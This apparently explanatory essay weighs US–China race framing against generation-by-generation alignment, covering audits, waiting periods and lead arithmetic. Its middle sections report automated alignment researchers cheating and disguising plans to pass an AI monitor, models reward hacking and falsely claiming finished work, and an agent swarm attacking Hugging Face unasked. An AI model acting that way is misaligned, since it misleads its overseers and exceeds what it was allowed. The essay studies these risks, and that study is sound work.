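# National-Security Framing of AGI and Careful Model-by-Model Alignment

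## The race framing and the plan to align AI one generation at a time

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though companies and researchers define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee it for systems that capable. Companies in the United States and China are still building more capable models, and American politicians and executives often describe the work as a race between the two countries. Some safety researchers hope to reach safe superintelligence by aligning one generation of models at a time, but this takes time that a country may not want to allow if it believes it is in a race.

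### Good enough to help with the next one

To align a superintelligence directly, developers would have to judge work and reasoning they could no longer follow. Model-by-model alignment avoids this by having developers align and check each generation of AI before they rely on it to help build and align the next. At each step, people use the systems they already trust to help them judge one that is only somewhat more capable.

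Sam Bowman (2024), in *The Checklist*, gave one of the fuller accounts of the idea. Bowman leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he presented the piece as his own opinion and not as company policy. He was writing about AI that could replace a person in any job that people can do remotely, AI research included. In outline, and with Bowman as the main guide, the argument runs like this:

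1. Human researchers align the first models that can do a large share of research work. These models are at or somewhat above the level of a human expert, so people can still follow most of what they do.
2. The researchers surround those models with safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Bowman listed automated monitoring, spot checks by people, and tests in which staff deliberately build a small misaligned system and see whether it can get past the defences.
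3. Under those safeguards, the models do much of the research on how to align their more capable successors. People keep enough understanding of the work to judge whether it is going well.
4. Developers check the successor, and only then hand it the research for the generation after.

The plan is appealing because it requires little at the start. Bowman thought that developers could tolerate some risk of misalignment in the early models, because nobody would yet trust those models with the highest-stakes decisions and people would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. But before anyone builds substantially superhuman systems, he wrote, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or something almost as hard, such as corrigibility (a system's reliable willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). The allowance for error therefore shrinks with each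 generation, while the systems become harder to understand. The plan depends on help from AI growing faster than the difficulty of the problem.

Like Bowman, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, put "AI for AI safety" near the centre of his approach to alignment, and automated alignment research in particular.

The plan depends on the checks between generations, because a model that does safety research is unusually well placed to sabotage it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2025) described two ways this could go wrong. Developers might distrust their best research tools and lose the benefit of them, or they might trust misaligned tools that sabotage the work unnoticed. The post was also pessimistic about whether developers would know which case they were in. It said they were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time,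 and even less likely to know that they did.

Without checks, even a small risk of misalignment in each generation accumulates over several generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five generations has an independent 5% chance of a misalignment that nobody notices. The chance that at least one of the five has such a misalignment is then about 23%. If checks let developers find and fix half of those cases, it falls to about 12%. Real generations would not be independent, and the dependence could raise or lower the risk. A flawed model might pass its flaw on, while a sound one might find a fault that people had missed.

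For this reason, much of Bowman's list concerns evidence. He wanted developers to write safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe under stated conditions, and to have a separate team attack the claims in them. Such checks are of little use if they cannot lead to a delay, and Bowman also wanted developers to prepare to pause, with no promise that adequate safeguards would arrive on any particular schedule.

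Some critics of the plan share its aims. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complained that Bowman tells developers to solve alignment without telling them how, in remarks that a reader copied beneath Bowman's post. The complaint is partly fair, because Bowman named research areas for the early models but mostly expected automated researchers to find the method for superhuman ones. In another long reply beneath the post, a commenter accepted the use of AI researchers but objected to the speed. The commenter wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between AI at the level of top human experts and anything wildly beyond it, and thought much of the danger came from crossing that distance quickly.

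Bowman expected to have little control over the speed. He warned that the period in which AI systems are useful research assistants and people can still follow them "may end abruptly" if the systems become good enough at AI research to set off rapid self-improvement. His list also makes staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the preparatory period, subject to what might be very demanding safety constraints, because this kind of safety work needs frontier models. A developer that follows the careful plan is therefore already in a race of some sort.

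### AGI as a contest between states

Race framing means describing AGI as a contest between states, chiefly the US and China, that one side must win for its security. It usually combines three claims: the first state to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, the rival is hostile and would misuse such an advantage, and the rival is close enough behind to leave little time.

President Trump made the claim of decisive advantage most briefly. He opposed calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called China the country most likely to overtake the US in AI, pointed to its autocratic government and surveillance state, and wrote that AI-enabled authoritarianism terrified him. Anthropic similarly argues in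 its policy paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI, and that America's task is largely to avoid squandering the advantage in computing power it already has.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but disputed the claim of decisive advantage. He asked which capabilities the US would lead on, by how much, and for how long. He saw no demonstration of how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, alliances and logistics also determine what a country can do.

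Defenders of the framing can reply by pointing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. If that process runs fast, a head start of a few months could grow into a lead that the other side never closes. But Bauschard asked why, if AI becomes powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant, we should assume that the United States would still control it. AI that powerful would make winning the race very valuable, but it would also make an alignment failure by the winner very dangerous.

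The race framing and the calls for caution grew up together, often among the same people:

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that urged the US to reach superintelligence before China.
- September 2024: Bowman published *The Checklist*.
- November 2024: a congressional commission on US–China relations proposed a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project.
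- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that led Amodei, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, to count one Chinese company among those near the frontier.
- July 2026: a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do.
- September 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in AI capabilities.
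- Later that month: Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence.
- November 2026: Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported.

By the autumn of 2026, Trump and Amodei agreed that the US must stay ahead of China but disagreed about what to do with its lead. Trump saw a slowdown as a threat to that lead. Amodei wanted to use some of it for safety, though he too rejected a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

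This leaves open whether the race framing leaves more or less time for careful alignment. It could leave more if fear of a rival leads the US government to do what companies cannot do alone. The government can restrict sales of advanced chips to China through export controls, which may keep China further behind. It can also legally permit American companies to slow down together; Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The framing leaves less time if officials come to see every month of testing as a month for China to catch up, or if China responds to an American push for dominance with its own.

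### Lead, spending the lead, and pacing

If one cyclist reaches the top of a steep descent seven minutes before another, she has a seven-minute lead. If she stops for three minutes to check her brakes, she uses up part of that lead but still starts down four minutes ahead. If she rides down at a speed her brakes can handle, she is pacing. She keeps moving, and how much of her lead she loses depends on how fast the other rider descends.

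In AI, the lead is the number of months the second-placed side needs to match what the first can do now. A developer or country spends the lead when it uses some of those months to check and align models instead of making them more capable. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei said explicitly that he did not mean an end to model training.

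The waiting period is a form of pacing that closely suits the model-by-model plan, because it puts a gap between finishing a model and using it to build the next. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for legislation, several times the wait that Anthropic imposed on itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) rightly distinguished such a wait from a delay in public release, since a company that withholds a finished model from customers can go on improving its capabilities internally.

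The article also used cycling to make a point that my two distant riders would miss.

The author argued that Chinese companies can keep up with less effort when they train on the outputs of American models or adopt techniques that American companies have already proved. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of that help. The author concluded that the US could slow down and keep more of its lead than many people expect.

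Whether the American lead is long enough depends on how much time alignment needs, and estimates of that vary widely. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's article put the lead at six or seven months. If both figures are right, the US could use up its whole lead and still have too little time, unless it lengthens the lead or China slows down too. Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less worried about China and thought the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026), in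 *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reached a similar view by measuring the advantage in computing power instead of months.

### Rivalry between countries and rivalry between companies

Much of the hurry in AI comes from American companies competing with each other for customers, staff and investment, which they would do even if no Chinese company existed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) argued that this contest for market share and investors' money creates the conditions for the worst outcomes. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning it at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety, and he hoped that Anthropic could set off a race to the top by showing rivals that careful practices attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz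 replied that Anthropic pursues this race to the top by also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages others to do both.

The two rivalries need different remedies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all operate under American law, so Congress could impose the same waiting period on each of them without any losing ground to the others. No authority stands above the US and China, so they would have to reach an agreement, and each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping it. Amodei's plan treats coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments as separate steps. The domestic step is easier in principle, though its supporters disagree about what it requires. Amodei wanted government help with the legal obstacles, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation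 to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a worldwide effort to pace development, The AI Daily Brief reported.

People easily confuse the rivalry among American AI companies with the rivalry between the US and China, because a company under pressure from an American competitor can cite China as its reason for haste. Asking who would gain from a particular delay helps tell them apart. If Anthropic waits two weeks before using a new model in its research, OpenAI may gain on it, but a Chinese company that is six months behind would not take the lead.

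The commercial race can nevertheless shorten the national lead. Companies earn money by releasing models, and Chinese developers can learn from a model once it is on sale. ChinaTalk's article considered a hypothetical case in which this learning gives China about six months of progress. If American companies held each new model back six months longer, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new material to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. The American companies' sales would be delayed.

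## What it takes to check one model before building the next

A waiting period is useful only if developers know more about a model at the end of it than they did at the start. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, the 2025 post that warned about misaligned research tools, gives one of the more concrete accounts of how they could learn more. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers may not know how to get alignment right on the first attempt, but with enough separate tests they could notice a failure and try again.

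### One careful step

The post is about early AGI, meaning systems roughly as good as human experts in at least some important fields. For a single model, the procedure goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of data and fine-tune it, which means training it further to be helpful, honest and harmless. They use people's judgements, other models' judgements and rewards for correct results.
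2. At several points during fine-tuning, they audit the model for misalignment with many methods at once. Some methods try to provoke bad behaviour, and others examine the model's internal workings.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause.
4. They go back to a version of the model from before the problem arose, change the training, and train forward again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing more. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks out of reach.
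6. They release the model gradually, to their own researchers and to customers, and keep monitoring it. A new warning sign sends them back to the third step.

To find a cause, developers might read training logs, inspect the data, or run the same test on versions saved at different times to see when the behaviour began. Sometimes the cause is simple, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled examples. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model exploited the scoring to earn rewards without properly doing the task. Adjusting the fine-tuning solved only part of the problem.

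Someone then has to decide whether a partial repair is good enough, often from ambiguous evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that behavioural tests do not cleanly separate mistakes from intentional bad behaviour. It proposed that developers react whenever well-informed experts come to think that a model is less aligned than expected or has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. It added that developers can reasonably investigate more risks, and in more depth, when they have some assurance that competitors are not already taking much greater ones. A race can therefore weaken an audit even if nobody shortens the schedule, because it changes which warning signs seem worth following up.

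A developer could make this decision in stages. It could first let the new model run experiments that people can repeat, then propose repairs, and only much later design the tests for its successor. The tests come last because an error in them could hide every other error, while an error in a repeatable experiment is fairly easy to find.

### Which parts can go faster

Suppose, for illustration, that a full audit takes two weeks, finding the cause of a failure takes one, and retraining takes two. Checking a model that passes its first audit takes two weeks. If the model fails twice and passes on the third attempt, the process takes twelve weeks, because each failure adds five. A schedule that allows only for the first audit will therefore hold only if the model passes it.

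Developers can safely save time on work that is mostly computing or reading. They can build audits while the model is training, run them at the same time, save copies of the model often so that they don't have to go far back to fix a problem, and use AI to search the logs. They can also try out the audits first on deliberately misaligned models like those on Bowman's list, built by colleagues who know every test.

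Skipping the search for a cause is much riskier. If developers only train the model not to do what the audit caught, they may remove that behavior but leave the tendency that produced it. They also need to repeat the full audit on the repaired model, since fixing one fault can introduce another.

Rare or slow failures also limit how quickly developers can check a model. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, developers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With enough computing power, they can do those runs in parallel. But if the misbehaviour appears only after a week of continuous work, finding it takes at least a week, however many computers they use.

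Besides taking time, each round of auditing and retraining selects slightly for models that the audits fail to catch. Anthropic thought that developers with excellent versions of all its proposed tests could plausibly repeat this process thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable. It warned that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could lead to failure.

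Even if the tests are equally good, a model that passes is less likely to be aligned when alignment is hard. Suppose an audit catches 80% of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one, and developers make independent attempts until one passes.

| Chance that an attempt is aligned | Average attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 2% |
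| 50% | 1.7 | 17% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 64% |

In the middle row, half of all attempts produce an aligned model that passes and a tenth produce a misaligned model that passes, so one in six passing models is misaligned. In the bottom row, developers spend more than three times as long as in the top row and should trust the resulting model far less.

### Whether AI researchers shorten the step

AI can already quickly try many repairs against existing tests, which is one part of the loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to fix. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training.

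For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the earlier results, wrote up a proposed training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor. Once the monitor approved the code, the researcher trained a small, publicly available model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The automated researchers were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also withheld one further test from them to check whether the repairs generalised.

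For each of the ten faults, the top-ranked method did better on that hidden test than the untrained model. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the automated researchers worked against only one test, the repair did not generalise, which supports Anthropic's insistence on many different tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, giving each person up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on each one the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the comparison favours the machines. The people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues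 preferred to see the result as an argument for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the tests, automated researchers finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

In a smaller experiment that came close to the model-by-model plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sixty hours would fit easily within the 14-day wait Anthropic later adopted.

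But 65% is probably too favourable. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced this figure, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a frontier model may well undergo.

Chen and colleagues counted 39 cases of cheating by their automated researchers among 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No confirmed case became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 both confirmed the cases and powered the researchers that cheated, so the checker and the researchers may have shared blind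 spots. Chen and colleagues also noted that their researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

All this concerns faults that already have a test. Somebody must still decide whether good scores mean that the model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI helpers could get this wrong even if none of them intended sabotage. Their main worry is that training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Most sciences can rely on later experiments to expose such errors, but in alignment the errors may not be exposed until a misaligned model has been released.

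Models already misreport their work, though people often catch them. Bowkis and colleagues cited company tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

AI help shortens the step mainly by speeding up the search for repairs. Much of the difficulty in judging the evidence becomes deciding whether to trust the AI. If it writes ten safety papers in a day, people have ten papers to check. Chen and colleagues expected even the repairs to slow down as the faults get harder, because some may appear only during days of independent work and need many long runs to observe. They worried that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, the AI systems that speed up safety research would speed up the race even more.

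### What the risks add up to over several generations

If each of five model generations has a 98% chance of being aligned, the chance that all five are aligned is about 90%. Lowering the chance for each generation to 90% reduces the chance for all five to about 59%.

Both figures are calculated as if failures were independent and permanent. Independence between generations matters less than it may seem. If a single shared mistake would ruin either all five generations or none, a 90% chance of success for each generation also means a 90% chance for the whole chain. Shared mistakes do much more harm among the tests of a single generation. Suppose developers have six tests that each catch half of all misaligned models. A misaligned model passes all six only about 1.6% of the time if the tests miss models independently, but half the time if they all have the same blind spot.

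This is one of the main reasons Bowkis and colleagues distrust large bodies of AI-written safety research. They imagined ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could undermine all of them, so together they are weaker evidence than they seem when counted separately. Copies of one AI system share training data and methods, so their papers may have more hidden assumptions in common than papers by ten people would.

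The bumpers procedure aims to make failures repairable, so that the assumption that they are permanent no longer holds. Suppose 10% of models start out misaligned, and developers catch and fully repair 80% of those before the model does any work on its successor. The chance of an unrepaired failure falls to 2% per generation, and the chance that the whole chain holds rises from 59% to about 90%. This improvement would come from checks and repairs alone, without a better method of aligning models at the first attempt. The repair has to come early, though, because a misaligned model that has helped to design the tests for the next one may have removed the test that would have exposed them both.

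Smaller steps, in which each model differs less from the one before, may each carry less risk, but developers would need more of them. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of success, all ten succeed only about 82% of the time. Splitting five steps into ten therefore lowers the total risk only if it cuts the risk in each step by more than half, and developers would have twice as many models to audit.

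### How much time researchers think they need

Researchers' estimates range from months to decades. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ties the time for safety work to how much political support it has. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company has only its own lead of two to nine months to use. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company with little support and limited computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

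Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the plans differ in more than time. A government willing to secure several years for safety work would probably also spend more on that work and supervise it more closely, so we cannot infer from these figures how much one extra month would reduce the risk. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people should put most of their effort into improving Plans C and D, where the time is shortest.

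In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, proposed a delay on the scale of Plan A, which would hold off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote the proposal. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, it would pause AI development in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo thought the problem could probably be solved, but not in three months. Overall, he forecast that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

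The project also published an alignment roadmap for a world with much less time than *AI 2040 Plan A* would provide. In that world a responsible company leads its competitors by somewhere between one and twelve months. The roadmap, which its authors call a very rough draft, divides the work into four phases:

- While AI is still too weak to speed up safety research very much, people prepare.
- Once AI makes the company's research labour about three times as fast, the company puts it to work on safety under strong safeguards. Capabilities keep growing.
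- When models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, and only their trustworthiness is in doubt, the company stops increasing their general capabilities. It spends most of its lead here.
- The company hands over the work of building successors to the models, with some of the lead remaining so that they can also proceed carefully.

This differs from giving every generation the same waiting period. The company saves most of its lead for one long stop, because more capable models can do more safety research per month. But it accepts more risk before then. If an earlier model is misaligned and nobody notices, it could already have damaged the research the stop depends on.

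A two-month lead would be too short for even one of the twelve-week steps imagined above, and a nine-month lead would be long enough for three. Whether three steps are enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic based its procedure on the hypothesis that a fairly small number of rounds will produce a model with no remaining warning signs, and that such a model is very likely aligned. If that is right, a lead of several months could be enough for early AGI. But the post also said that aligning even a human-expert-level model might be enormously slow and expensive. In that case, Anthropic wrote, the plan can succeed only if competition and regulation let developers take as long as they need.

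## How long the American lead is and how much of it could go to alignment

The best argument that race framing helps careful alignment is that a country well ahead can slow down without falling behind. On this argument, the lead is time that developers can use for alignment. If the US had no lead over China, any time American developers spent on checks would put them behind.

Amodei argued along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Two things had since changed his mind. AI had begun to advance much faster that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could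 take over the entire internet.

Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. Democracies should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quoted these passages in December 2026. Amodei's concern was partly military, but in a passage Bauschard quoted, he also expected Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If the US slowed down by more than its lead, the most capable models might belong to developers who had taken less care.

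### What the measurements cover

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The four-month lag that people also quote is between open and closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months, or eight points on Epoch's index. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months. Many leading open models are Chinese, but the comparison includes open models from any country and covers a much shorter period.

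The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in April. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some private ones, which are harder to train for. As an American agency, CAISI has some interest in the answer, but it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the longer lag it found.

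The American lead looks wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked the models to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 attempts, while the best American models did in about 20 of 41. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries, so it is already good enough to threaten small, poorly defended networks.

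Estimates from late 2026 are close to Epoch's average or a little longer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk's December article also arrived at nine months. It added two months to Epoch's seven because Epoch dates models by their public release, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, also from December, put the lag at six and a half months.

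Other figures suggest almost no lead is left. Tech Jack Solutions reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed". The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared scores on LiveBench, a general test on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

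### How a gap of 3% can be a lag of months

A lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. If the leader gains half a percentage point a month, a gap of three points is a lag of six months.

Scores also bunch together near the top of a test. CAISI's method allows for this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then using the difference to calculate the probability that the model solves the task. Every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 99.7% of easy tasks that DeepSeek solves 96% of the time, a gap of less than four percentage points, and about 58% of hard tasks that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time.

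CAISI's results follow roughly this pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to another programming language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
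| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

A customer who mostly needs to solve school-level math problems can reasonably treat the two models as equals. The lower half of the table matters more for the model-by-model plan, because research on new AI systems involves long, unfamiliar software tasks.

The gap also tends to look narrowest in comparisons made just after a Chinese release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. The model had not become worse, but American companies had released newer ones in those two months.

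### How long a slowdown can last

Suppose the leader is ahead by L months of progress at its usual speed, and the rival moves at v times that speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up after L/v months. With a six-month lead, that takes about 6.7 months if v = 0.9 and four months if v = 1.5.

If the leader slows to a fraction s of its usual speed instead of stopping, the rival gains v − s months of progress each month and catches up after L/(v − s) months. If s is at least as large as v, the rival never catches up. For a six-month lead:

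| What the leader does | Rival catches up at v = 0.9 | Rival catches up at v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 6.7 months | 4 months |
| Continues at half speed | 15 months | 6 months |
| Continues at full speed | Never | 12 months |

If the rival is slightly slower, the leader gains more time from a long slowdown than from a stop. At half speed, it gives up 7.5 months of progress over the 15 months before the rival catches up, compared with 6.7 months if it stops. If the rival is faster, the leader loses its lead within a year even without slowing down. It then has less reason to protect every month of its lead, and more reason to use the time for safety or to seek an agreement while it is still ahead.

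It is hard to say which column is closer to the truth. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That gives v of about 1.4. With Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months without any slowdown. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Epoch's figures imply that v was slightly below 1 if the lag of open models grew from three months to four.

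A stop would also lower v, because Chinese companies would have less new American work to learn from. ChinaTalk's author estimated that without any such help, these companies would be 13 or 14 months behind. If v fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a six-month lead would last ten months.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time waiting periods would take from the American lead. Suppose that American companies all release frontier models on the same schedule, finishing two each a year, and make no progress during the wait after each one. This overstates the lost time, since they could continue other work. At v = 0.9, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use 28 days a year, while the US would gain about 36 days a year on China at full speed. American companies could therefore wait 14 days after each model indefinitely without losing their lead.

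With the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested, a six-month lead would last about 26 months at 60 days or 15 months at 90 days. The companies would have spent seven or eight months of that time waiting. That would allow a lot of safety research, but it is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

### Theft and faster research

Theft can remove the lead overnight. If China steals the newest American model, L falls to zero. If it steals one that is a month of progress behind the newest, L falls to one, and at v = 0.9 China needs about five weeks to catch up with a leader who has stopped. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft, and cited a 2024 RAND study on how far AI companies are from being able to keep out a state's spies.

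Some of the lead may therefore be best spent on security. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China steals the best model and wipes out a six-month lead. The expected lead is then 3.6 months. If American companies stop for a month to improve their security, and this halves the chance of theft, the lead shrinks to roughly five months, but they have an 80% chance of keeping it, so the expected lead rises to four months.

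Whoever steals a model still needs computers to run it. Parrack estimated that the US has nine times China's computing power, so it could run about nine times as much AI even if both countries had equally capable models. He also thought that a leading American company, with about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate v would be about 0.53, and the US could rebuild a six-month lead in roughly 13 months. This is probably too optimistic, because with v that low, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind since 2023. They have not, perhaps because Chinese companies can copy so much.

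Recursive self-improvement makes each month of lead worth more. Suppose American models pass a threshold at which AI triples the speed of research, and Chinese models reach it six months later. In those six months, the Americans make as much progress as they would have made in 18 months at the old pace. The lag is still six months, but the gap in ability is three times as large. Someone who expects this will be much more reluctant to give up a month of the lead for alignment.

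It can also make the lead run out sooner. Suppose the US stops when it is six months ahead, and Chinese models are two months of progress short of the threshold. At v = 0.9, they reach it in 2.2 months. Their speed then triples, and they cover the remaining four months of progress in another 1.5 months, so the lead lasts 3.7 months instead of the 6.7 it would have lasted at a constant speed.

This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's idea of saving most of the lead for one long stop just before handing research over to AI, because a rival may be accelerating by then too. A late stop is still more useful than an earlier one if AI has also tripled the speed of safety research, since 3.7 months would then produce about 11 months of work at the old pace. But if AI speeds up safety research less than it speeds up capabilities, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner feared, waiting for better AI assistants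 may lose more time than they save.

### Whether safety is too small a cost to matter

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander argued that most of what governments had asked for by then would barely reduce the American lead. He estimated that America had ten times China's computing power and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 would probably cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay could raise the share to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

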